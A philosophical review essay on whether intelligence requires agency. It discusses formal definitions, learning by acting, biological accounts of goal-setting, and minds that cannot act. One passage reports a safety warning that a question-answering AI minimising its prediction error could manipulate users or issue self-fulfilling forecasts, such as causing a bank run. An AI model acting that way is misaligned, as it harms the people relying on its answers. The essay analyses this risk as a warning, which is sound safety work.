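A defender could reply that definitions aren't true or false, only more or less useful. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes this approach, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose criteria for a good definition of a vague concept are similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. The goal-based definition is exact and has led to a rich theory, so there is a good case that it is useful. But on this defence, "intelligence requires agency" is a recommendation about how to use a word, and someone who prefers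 another definition isn't mistaken about machines.

Chen compares six definitions of intelligence and finds prediction the most promising basis, but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. A weather program's forecasts benefit farmers but not the program, so the program would presumably meet only half of this definition. The definition is a reasonable compromise for comparing whole agents, which is Chen's aim, but it gives less reason to deny that forecasting alone is a kind of intelligence.

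### Is a question-answering model already an agent?

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system could in theory have high cognitive ability without agency. But they add that a language model that answers questions in a persistent world is an agent "whose action space is text-output", though it has less control over its surroundings than most agents. Its answers affect what people do, and therefore what they ask next. If this is right, the goal-based measure applies to chat models, and the intelligent predictor is no longer a counterexample.

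Whether the reply succeeds depends on what "agent" means. In Legg and Hutter's formal framework, an agent can be any rule that turns a history into outputs. Their examples include a person pushing buttons on a keyboard and an algorithm that generates the digits of the square root of e. A chat model is an agent in this sense, but so is a pocket calculator, which makes the claim that intelligence requires agency trivial, just as it is if thermostats count as agents.

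In the sense that matters here, an agent selects its outputs at least partly for the effects they will have. Adding a requirement that the outputs have lasting effects doesn't help much to identify agents. A printed tide table isn't an agent, but it affects when sailors leave harbour and perhaps what they look up next.

Genewein and colleagues argue that some oracles meet this condition. If an oracle's goal is to minimise its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. For example, an oracle might publish forecasts about whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If it forecasts a rush, frightened customers cause one 90% of the time. If it forecasts calm, customers stay calm 70% of the time. An oracle that picks the forecast most likely to come true will forecast a rush and probably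 cause one. It is reasonable to call this oracle an agent because it chose its forecast for the effect it would have.

Another model could learn only from old records of banks, whose fate its forecasts couldn't have influenced. It would use a bank's finances to estimate the chance of a run. Publishing the estimate might still frighten people, but the model wouldn't have selected it for that effect. This model might encode exactly as much knowledge about banking as the other oracle.

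So the reply shows that an oracle can be an agent, and suggests checking whether its outputs influence the outcomes that developers use to train it or that it uses to choose its answers. Genewein and colleagues intend this as a warning about safety, and it is a serious one. But it fails as a defence of the thesis, because only the loose sense of "agent" covers both oracles, and the thesis is trivial in that sense.

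### Does scoring well on a reward require wanting it?

One of Legg and Hutter's simple environments has only two actions, "up" and "down", and gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. A device that alternated between the two actions would perform perfectly even if it couldn't detect rewards, so success in a single environment doesn't require wanting anything.

It is harder to succeed in many environments this way. In the opposite environment, which rewards repetition, the metronome would get no reward. Any fixed sequence of actions that gains reward in one of these environments loses it in the other, while a system that responds to rewards can find out which environment it is in and adjust. Broad success therefore requires a system to select behaviour according to the reward it brings, which already amounts to goal-directedness.

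On this view, a system can be intelligent without wanting anything in a rich sense. Legg and Hutter discuss the philosopher Ned Block's example of a machine that converses intelligently by looking up prepared answers in an enormous table. They reply that they don't care how a system succeeds, and that even an absurdly large table would count as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. The table's entries would have to depend on the rewards received so far, but few people would say it had desires.

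This view also raises the question of whose goal the reward represents. Legg and Hutter say that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state and rewards the agent. In an intelligence test, the tester acts as the goal system. A high score shows that a system can serve goals someone else sets, but not whether it would pursue anything once the rewards stopped.

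*The Start Button Problem* also separates success from wanting, in a thought experiment about robots in an automated car factory. The robots find that a part is missing and improvise a substitute from other parts. The paper argues that they decided nothing and only executed a program that made them adaptable. A goal-based measure would count the working car as a success whether or not the robots decided anything. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore doesn't support the view that real agency requires making one's own decisions, since a system could score well on it without making any.

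### Chollet's definition and whether it needs goals

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to treating success at tasks as intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn it, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a strong chess program may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

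Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of the solution the system starts with, and experience measures how much relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution must differ from the simplest program that handles the training examples, after allowing for what the system starts with. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the possible courses of training.

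Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. The other has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5, so its result is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The first counts as twice as intelligent because it needed less prior knowledge and experience to reach the same skill. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, since slow learners receive less reward, but it does not penalise built-in knowledge. Block's giant table could score extremely well on their measure and would score very badly on Chollet's.

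Chollet's definition needs a standard of success, because every task has a scoring function, but it doesn't seem to need a system that pursues goals in the world. His framework explicitly covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and need not affect anything outside itself. Chollet assumes that the learner has the "goal" of producing skilled programs, but he puts the word in quotation marks and doesn't try to model why the learner would pursue it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also interprets the definition as applying whether or not a system sets its own goals, though it notes that Chollet doesn't say whether performing tasks on request is enough.

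The definition does exclude some predictors, because they can't go on learning. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and considers only the learner intelligent. A protein-structure program that has finished training would be a skill program, and giving it a goal and tools without the ability to go on learning wouldn't make it intelligent.

Chollet's original benchmark, ARC, fits this reading. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid, with no environment to explore. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version as the first major change of format since 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the test-taker enters an interactive, turn-based environment without instructions or a stated objective, and has to explore the environment,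 model how it works, decide what to aim for and carry out a plan.

The new test measures what its designers call "agentic intelligence", a phrase that would be redundant if all intelligence were agentic. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can work out what to do in an unfamiliar game, so a machine that couldn't would fall short of this standard, as would one that couldn't learn arithmetic. This is a good argument that fully general intelligence includes the ability to act as an agent, but it doesn't show that a system without this ability has no intelligence.

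## The view that intelligence is learned by acting

Even a system that now only answers questions may have had to act in order to become intelligent. Chai and Railton base this claim on how trial and error works and how animals evolved. Other researchers supported it with game-playing programs and an experiment on kittens.

### How acting teaches

Chai and Railton's argument has roughly four steps:

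1. An agent chooses an action because it expects a certain result.
2. The action tests that expectation, because the result may turn out differently.
3. When it does, the agent has evidence that its model of the world is wrong, and can revise it.
4. A better model allows better actions, which lead to new situations and test new expectations.

Acting on an expectation tests it. For example, a child who expects a tower of six blocks to hold a seventh might add one, see the tower fall, and build the next tower with a wider base.

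The same process could explain how intelligence evolved. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Later animals could plan, learn more and solve problems in more kinds of environment. Chai and Railton conclude that agency and intelligence had to develop together, because gains in each made further gains in the other possible.

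This shows fairly clearly that acting helps learning, but not that acting is necessary, which is a much stronger claim. Someone who only watches the child can also learn from the falling tower, and a weather forecaster learns from tomorrow's weather without affecting it. The child's advantage is being able to choose which tower to test instead of waiting for somebody to build it. Whether some facts about cause and effect are impossible to learn by watching is a separate, more formal question. A single highly capable learner that never acted would refute the stronger claim.

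Evolution is also weak evidence about machines. An animal that predicted well but never acted would starve, so evolution could hardly have produced intelligence without agency, even if such intelligence is possible. A machine that only predicts can keep running because engineers supply its electricity.

Chai and Railton think a system solves problems by its own capacity, rather than by luck or outside manipulation, partly because it keeps adjusting to the results of its actions. This seems too strict, since an expert who had stopped learning could still solve problems with what they already knew. Chai and Railton also grant that AI agents have become more general because of models trained on huge amounts of text, images and video. A model has no influence over the data it is trained on in this way, so much of the breadth of current agents comes from learning without acting.

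### Learning from experience instead of from people

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that AI must now learn mainly from experience, meaning data a system generates by interacting with its environment. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that developers are running out of human data that would improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. They also argue that artificial data from a fixed procedure soon becomes too easy for an improving system, while experience stays challenging because a stronger system gets into harder situations.

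They also want rewards to depend on what an action leads to. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, the system can't discover a good recipe that experts underrate, but it can if the reward comes from people who eat the cake and report whether they liked it.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical statements. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience adds a great deal to human data, but because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it doesn't show that experience could have replaced them.

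Silver and Sutton make the fairly modest claim that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence on many important topics, and they credit language models with great generality. A system that was competent at all those topics but never improved would still be intelligent by most standards.

Sutton took a harder line in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel. Patel suggested that a program must build a model of the world to predict the text of the internet. Sutton replied that language models only mimic people, who do have models of the world. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they don't change when something unexpected happens.

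The first part of this seems overstated. A program that learns to continue "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" has to predict how glass behaves as well as what writers say. People rarely write down what everyone knows, so text is an incomplete record, but it still records a lot of what happened.

On the second part, Patel pointed out that models often abandon one approach to a mathematical problem and try another. Both are partly right, since a model can adjust within a conversation but keeps the lesson only if a scaffold saves it or developers use it in training. Failing to retain lessons after training is a weakness, but a model could have it however it was trained.

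Patel also asked why developers can't start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that methods built on human knowledge have always eventually lost to methods that learn from experience and improve with more computing power. That record deserves some weight, but AlphaProof, which Sutton's paper presents as an early sign of the new era, started from human knowledge.

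Sutton and Patel also disagreed about children. Sutton said that infants learn by trying things, that imitation isn't a basic process of animal learning, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed about the hunters but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Even if it is small, it seems to account for much of the difference between people and squirrels. If so, a human who learned only from their own actions would fall well short of normal human abilities.

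### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is the leading example of a machine that learned by acting, without human examples. Its developers gave it only the rules of a board game, and it learned by playing against itself.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to look ahead, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search chose and to the game's result. Play is close to random at first, but the improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

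Genewein and colleagues report that this process led to superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton infer that it learned better without human assumptions.

AlphaZero shows that a system can reach outstanding ability in a narrow area just by acting. But it could use the rules to work out the exact result of every move, and losing did no harm. Both advantages are rare outside games.

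Sutton's own remarks suggest a further limit. When Patel mentioned the success of language models in mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, because "the empirical world has to be learned". Chess is like mathematics in this respect, since AlphaZero only had to work out what the rules implied. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this type didn't move from simulations to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that human data gave later systems their range.

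### The kitten carousel

The best-known evidence from animals is a 1963 experiment on physical movement by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism transmitted its movements to a carrier that held the other, so the two had similar visual input but only one controlled it. Most kittens spent between 9 and 63 hours in the carousel, and two of the passive ones spent 126.

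Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass that looks shallow on one side and deep on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 of their trials. The passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visual skills.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews this experiment and its follow-ups. In one follow-up, kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding. They later passed the cliff test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye, so riding had not simply made them afraid to move. Held's team also had people wear prisms that shifted what they saw. People adapted if they walked around but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they drove it themselves. Adapting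 apparently required control over the kind of movement being tested, not just any movement.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results, especially those of the kitten study, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. One team suspected that the passive kittens had just paid less attention, so they gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens in both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one, while kittens that saw as much light but had nothing to hold their attention did not.

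The kittens that watched the toy cars learned about depth without walking anywhere, which is a serious problem for Held and Hein's conclusion. Bermejo and colleagues reply that these kittens were still active in a sense, since they could move their heads and attend to what interested them. They say activity might only help learning, be necessary for it, or be part of what learning is, and they favour the last two views. Counting attention as activity makes their position easier to defend but less relevant to machines, because a program that learns which parts of its input to use might then count as active too.

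It is also unclear what the passive kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* describes the possibility that they saw exactly what the active kittens saw but had not yet learned to connect it with their own movements. If so, the experiment shows that acting well takes practice, which few people would dispute.

### Children with severe motor impairment

If intelligence depended on moving around and handling things, children who can barely do either should reason poorly. Spinal muscular atrophy type 1, a genetic disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Signs appear in the first six months of life, and untreated children never sit unsupported. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) tested 22 children with the disease, aged 3 to 11.

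The children had to choose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, using their eyes or eyebrows if necessary. The median IQ was 120, compared with a population average of 100, and it was the same for the more and the less severely affected children. Thirteen children also took a grammar test, and their median score was average.

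These results are strong evidence against the idea that a child needs to walk or handle objects normally to reason well. However, only two of the 22 children had the subtype whose signs appear at or soon after birth, and the study left out children who could not reliably signal yes and no. Even the weakest children in the study could look around and get responses from their parents, so none had learned entirely without acting.

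More recent evidence is less favourable. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 children with the same disease who had received modern drugs. At about two years old, 14 of them scored below the average range for cognition. Cognitive scores rose with fine motor skill, such as the use of the hands (a correlation of 0.65), but had no significant relationship with larger movements. The correlation doesn't settle whether handling objects helps young children to think, because tests for two-year-olds often require them to use their hands, and a third factor could affect both abilities. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* also describes two children who had cognitive impairments.

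The evidence from kittens and children suggests that acting helps a learner and that surprisingly little of it is enough, but this evidence can't show whether a learner could learn without acting at all.

### The abstraction barrier

Some researchers think that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones, a hypothesis called the "abstraction barrier". People formed concepts such as force by observing the world and testing ideas against it, and language models inherit those concepts from text. Genewein and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an open question. They credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who himself argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without "an experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality.

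They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Similarly, Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. In their view, people got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments.

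The prediction is plausible, but the model in the thought experiment lacks both the later concepts and the measurements that later physicists were trying to explain, such as those of the light that hot objects give off. A model that had those measurements might get much further, still without acting. Astronomers have learned a great deal about stars without being able to move or alter them. The thought experiment therefore supports a need for data about the world more than a need to act in it.

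Someone has to collect the data. Genewein and colleagues point out that new physical concepts are only useful if they survive tests against reality, and that these tests take time because a chemical reaction doesn't speed up when a computer does. If this barrier is real, AI might improve only as fast as experiments allow. That would still leave open whether the system that thinks of the concepts also has to run the experiments.

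AI has since proved major open theorems, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. This refutes the idea that such systems can only repeat what people already know. It is less clear that it refutes the abstraction barrier, which is about concepts. Human mathematicians had already stated the conjecture in their own terms, and combining existing ideas in a new way can be enough to prove a new theorem. A proof may also introduce a new concept, but to find out, mathematicians would have to study it, and they would need some standard for telling a new concept from a clever combination of old ones. Mathematics also doesn't require anyone to extract concepts from raw observations, which is the ability these systems lack according to the hypothesis.

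These proofs also can't easily show whether text alone is enough. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training, which often include practice tasks with reinforcement learning, have started to use more computing than the initial training on text. If a system trained this way came up with a truly new concept, Sutton could credit the trial and error, and Patel could credit the human writing it started from.

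## The view that real intelligence needs goals of one's own

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for reaching goals that its developers chose. Some philosophers and biologists think such a system can't have general intelligence, however well it performs, because general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. If they are right, giving a language model tools, memory and experience won't make it generally intelligent, since its goals will still come from outside.

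### Jaeger's argument

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives a detailed version of this view based on biology. Jaeger lists seven marks of general intelligence: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks that only the first three can be properly formalised and that AI is limited to those.

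His argument starts from the fact that organisms make and maintain themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of which form its membrane, and the membrane helps maintain the chemical conditions the metabolism needs. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis, and the cell dies if the process stops.

Jaeger infers that things matter to organisms. Sugar is good for a cell and poison is bad for it because the cell has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. This kind of agency doesn't require thought or intention, so even bacteria have it. A program has nothing comparable at stake. It doesn't try to keep existing, and it works just as well if someone erases it and reloads it later.

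An organism can then frame problems because some things matter to it. Jaeger uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem has a definite start and target, with a finite set of possible routes between them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so a creature has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general. A program that searches for the relevant facts needs a well-defined set of places to look, but defining that set requires a prior judgement about what is relevant, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because it has evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins.

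The last premise is that algorithms receive their problems already framed. People supply the code, the data and the target that defines success. Jaeger thinks this is true even of a language model, whose task is to find correlations in order to complete text. A robot body wouldn't change this, because engineers would also have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software. A cell builds its own equivalents, since its genes encode the enzymes that read and copy them.

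Jaeger concludes that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence, and predicts that if anyone creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory. Larger models wouldn't change this, because in his view agency depends on how a system is organised. He accepts that programs outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs. AI's recent proofs of major theorems are therefore consistent with his view, at least where people had already stated exactly what needed proving.

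### The enactive account of agency

Enactive theories hold that minds arise from a living body's activity in its surroundings. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) draw on these theories to set out three conditions that an autonomous agent must meet, all of which a bacterium can illustrate.

- **Individuality:** the system makes itself into something distinct from its surroundings, as a bacterium does by building its membrane.
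- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system starts and sustains its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium does this when it swims, but not when a current carries it along.
- **Normativity:** the system acts by norms of its own. A bacterium that swims away from sugar is doing badly by the standard of its own survival, whatever anyone else wants from it.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the first condition because it is not the product of its own activity, and the third because it doesn't generate its own goals. They conclude that it partly fails the second because it is not the lasting source of its interactions. Agent systems probably do better than chat models on the second condition, since they can keep working for an hour after a single instruction.

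They add that a model's activity doesn't directly affect the model. This is true of its weights during a conversation, but doubtful for reinforcement learning, where a model's own attempts determine how its weights change. They could reply that the developers' training program makes those changes.

They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and "a library-that-talks". The image is apt, and it also offers a reply to Legg and Hutter's remark that a library can't use its knowledge for any purpose, because a library that talks can at least apply its knowledge to its visitors' purposes.

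This verdict is only about agency. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the view that language models are stupid machines, and observe that the models produce results very similar to those that require high intelligence in people. Someone could therefore accept that language models aren't autonomous agents and still think Jaeger is wrong about their intelligence.

### Agency as feedback control

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a less demanding account in *Agency and Intentionality* (2025). He argues that nature can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, so it builds some organisms as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. For example, a lizard chasing a beetle turns when the beetle turns, and may give up if the beetle gets under a rock. A thermostat also compares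 a reading with a target, but it doesn't decide between different ways of reaching that target.

In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency among the ancestors of modern humans. He calls early vertebrates goal-directed agents, early mammals intentional agents and early apes rational agents. Early humans could also act together as a shared agent. He thinks this shared agency let people create the cultures in which their most complex abilities develop.

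This structure doesn't require a system to have made its own body or chosen its own goals. The agent system that repaired the online shop's code had a goal, selected actions and checked their results, so it had at least the outline of this structure. Tomasello (2025) suggests in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that developers who want more human-like AI could learn from the series of increasingly complex designs that evolved.

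*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. This is true of every animal, but animals were the only serious candidates for such agency until recently, so the pattern is weak evidence about whether a machine could have the same structure.

### Systems that look agentic and systems with agency from within

Two recent papers distinguish apparent agency from agency that comes from within, but they define "within" differently. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) call a system "agentic" if it appears to act autonomously and pursue goals. They call it "agential" if it is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself. At present, arguably only organisms are agential. Tools that don't appear to have agency are "non-agentic".

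They think agents built on language models have an "agentic facade", meaning that they behave like agents on bounded problems, but inside they transform large arrays of numbers, and talk of beliefs or goals adds nothing precise to that description. This argument isn't strong on its own, because a description of a human brain in terms of cells and chemicals wouldn't mention beliefs or goals either.

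Gardner and Baulin largely share Jaeger's view of agency but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about intelligence. They suggest that it might arise in systems nobody designs as agents, such as distributed networks, materials that compute through their physical properties, or world models that a program can operate on directly. So the biological account of agency doesn't by itself imply that intelligence requires agency.

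*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) contrasts agentic systems with "agentive" ones. An agentic system owes its competence to workflows that engineers built around it, while an agentive system has the necessary structures inside it. The paper proposes a design with five such structures, called the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC) architecture:

1. The system breaks its goals down into a hierarchy of smaller ones.
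2. It has an identity that changes over time.
3. It makes decisions by simulating their consequences in a separately trained world model.
4. A learned component, the configurator, handles self-regulation.
5. It directs its own learning. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, the system updates its weights both from real use and from hypothetical sequences of events that its world model generates.

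A system of this kind running a warehouse might break the goal of on-time deliveries into goals for stock and staffing, simulate a change of supplier before making it, and train itself on imagined shortages. An agentic system could do much of this too, but its developers would have to build planning and memory into the scaffold.

The GIC system would be agentive but not agential, because it wouldn't manufacture its own parts. A bacterium is agential but probably not agentive, since it presumably can't try out plans in a simulation. A system can also have a goal without having chosen it. Developers could train a goal into a model so thoroughly that no scaffold had to state it, and Jaeger would still say the goal came from them.

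There are also reasons to leave some structures outside the model. *Critique of Agent Model* would keep agentive systems under human oversight, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the present split between a predictive model and the engineered software that runs it makes governance easier. The split also creates a bottleneck for control, so designers have to trade autonomy, robustness and oversight against one another. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle dispute that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, it matters less whether a structure is inside or outside the model.

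### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

Jaeger's conclusion follows partly from his list, which makes setting one's own goals essential to general intelligence. A system that can't do so then lacks general intelligence by definition. To persuade someone who would leave that item off the list, he needs to show that where a goal comes from affects what a system can do.

Intelligence doesn't seem to need goals of one's own in simple cases. Suppose two engineers produce identical designs for a bridge, one because she has wanted to build it since childhood and the other because her employer told her to. It is hard to see why the first design took more intelligence. Wanting to build the bridge might make an engineer work harder or notice more, but then her design would probably be better, and we could judge it on that basis. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) adopts a definition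 that allows any agent to have any goals, and notes that stronger definitions require goals that are somehow intrinsic to the agent. Meeting the weaker definition seems to be enough for solving problems.

An organism with implanted goals is a harder test. Imagine that a surgeon gives a mathematician an overwhelming desire to classify beetles. The mathematician would presumably be just as intelligent the next day, although she would use her intelligence differently. Jaeger could reply that she is still an organism whose basic goal is to stay alive, so the surgeon has changed only a secondary goal. But some people give up their lives for a cause, and we don't usually think they reason less well because of it.

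A better reply is that intelligence includes the ability to revise one's goals. If the mathematician kept sorting beetles while her house burned down, we would have some reason to call her less intelligent than before. This seems right, but the problem would be that her desire was too rigid, which would be just as much a problem if she had been born with it. *Mind Everywhere* similarly counts openness to having a goal changed as one mark of goal-directedness.

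It is also unclear whether organisms get their goals from within. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defends a theory in which something outside an organism can direct it, as polarised light directs a beetle. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define agents as systems whose goals always depend partly on their history, behavioural repertoire and environment. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's attraction to sugar, roughly as training shapes a model's tendencies.

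Defenders can say that natural selection is not an agent with purposes, and that sugar is good for the bacterium itself, while a model's success is good for its users. This is a real difference in who benefits, but not in how capable the system is.

Jaeger also holds that the behaviour of organisms can't be reduced to physics and chemistry. *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, rejects the related claim that physiological mechanisms and natural selection can't explain agency. It argues that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolve through natural selection, explain the same phenomena better. If so, a machine with similar mechanisms could in principle have similar agency. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* is more favourable to talk of agency, but it also undermines Jaeger's boundary because it holds that goals in their most primitive form don't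 depend on what a system is made of. It models the simplest case as a circuit that keeps a quantity steady, as a thermostat does.

### Can a machine frame a problem?

Jaeger's argument depends most on the premise that algorithms only receive problems someone has already framed. This is true of language models in one sense, because their developers define exactly what counts as a good prediction. But that definition doesn't frame the problems users bring later. For example, a user might write, "My sister hasn't spoken to me since the wedding. What should I do?" Nobody has specified a target or a finite set of steps. A useful reply has to pick out what matters, perhaps by asking what happened at the wedding.

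Agent systems face the same difficulty over longer tasks. Foster says their goals are often under-specified or conflicting, and their environments are open, meaning that no complete model of the task determines in advance which observations are relevant.

There is also evidence about common sense and ambiguity, two of the abilities that Jaeger thinks AI systems cannot achieve. He writes that a purely syntactic system has no room for double meanings. But Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models can explain jokes, though with notable limitations. They also cite work declaring that the Winograd schema challenge, a test of common sense, is obsolete. In a typical question from that test, the test-taker reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and must say what is too big.

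Jaeger could call all of this mimicry, but that reply would weaken his argument. The premise about framing is meant to explain why a system without its own goals is limited in what it can do. If mimicry also works on problems that nobody has framed, lacking such goals is not much of a limit.

His example of the bacterium raises a similar difficulty. He says it can deal with the problem of relevance because it has evolved mechanisms for distinguishing nutrients from toxins. But a trained spam filter also has mechanisms for distinguishing junk mail from ordinary mail. Only the bacterium has a stake in the result, but it isn't obvious that this makes it any better at sorting.

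A more promising defence is that one can only understand what matters to others if something matters to oneself. A lawyer can turn a client's vague complaint into a legal case partly because she knows what it is like to lose money or be treated unfairly. A program has only descriptions of such experiences, so it might fail when a situation differs from all of them. This empirical prediction could turn out to be true in some areas. But the lawyer frames the problem around her client's concerns, not her own, which suggests that the essential thing is to understand somebody's concerns, whether or not they are one's own.

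### Is self-maintenance a sign of intelligence or only of life?

Bacteria maintain themselves well, and Jaeger himself says that their agency involves no cognition. So self-maintenance can't be enough for intelligence, and his argument has to rest on the claim that intelligence requires it.

Suppose engineers built a machine that could make all its own parts and had to keep doing so to survive. Its supplies of energy and raw materials would matter to it in Jaeger's sense. It is unclear why this would make the machine better at interpreting a contract or choosing a scientific hypothesis, tasks that have little to do with its survival.

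Defenders can point out, as Barandiaran and Almendros do, that minds arose in nature from the evolution of agency and not from playing chess. But machines might become intelligent in another way, so this argument has the same weakness as the evolutionary argument about learning by acting.

Self-maintenance might still explain why a being starts to investigate things without being asked. A system with nothing at stake could be very good at answering questions without ever raising one. Some researchers hope to give AI systems this initiative without making them alive. *The Tao of Agency* (Sarkar, 2026) discusses "autotelic" AI, which generates its own goals. Its possible ingredients include intrinsic motivation and homeostasis, the regulation of a system's own internal state. Sarkar finds that an autotelic agent must be embedded in its environment, but that this isn't enough. Jaeger would object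 that people had still designed the process that generated the goals, but the goals themselves could be ones nobody had thought of.

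## The view that intelligence and agency can come apart

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that agency and intelligence are separate things that happen to occur together in animals. If they are right, a system could understand a great deal without acting, or act without understanding anything. The philosophers argue partly from imaginary cases, while the computer scientists are trying to design a machine that understands the world without trying to change it.

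### Minds that cannot act

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines the Weather Watchers, a species of intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they take a deep interest in the local weather. A Weather Watcher may see dark clouds, expect rain and hope it holds off. But Weather Watchers can't move, speak or signal, and they aren't disposed to try.

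Strawson uses the Weather Watchers to argue against the view that having a mind consists partly in being disposed to behave in certain ways. On that view, a creature that hopes for sunshine must at least tend to do whatever it thinks would bring sunshine. The Weather Watchers have hopes but no such tendencies, so the view is wrong if they are possible. Elsewhere in the book, Strawson takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head", which allows for a mind with no outward effects.

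*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions a similar real condition. A person with locked-in syndrome, an almost complete paralysis, may be very intelligent but unable to act on the world. However, most such patients can still move their eyes, and they usually acted normally for years before they fell ill, whereas a Weather Watcher has never acted. Someone who thinks that intelligence has to be learned by acting could accept that the patient is intelligent and still doubt that a Weather Watcher could ever have learned to understand rain. Strawson doesn't need to explain how it learned, because his argument is about what it is to have a mind. The thought experiment therefore counts against the claim that agency is part of what "intelligence" means, but not against the claim that intelligence has to be learned by acting.

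One objection is that thinking is itself a kind of action. A Weather Watcher that wonders about tomorrow's weather might recall what followed similar clouds, count the days since the last storm, and start again if it loses count. These look like actions, chosen for a purpose and corrected when they fail. If they are actions, the Weather Watchers lack only bodily agency.

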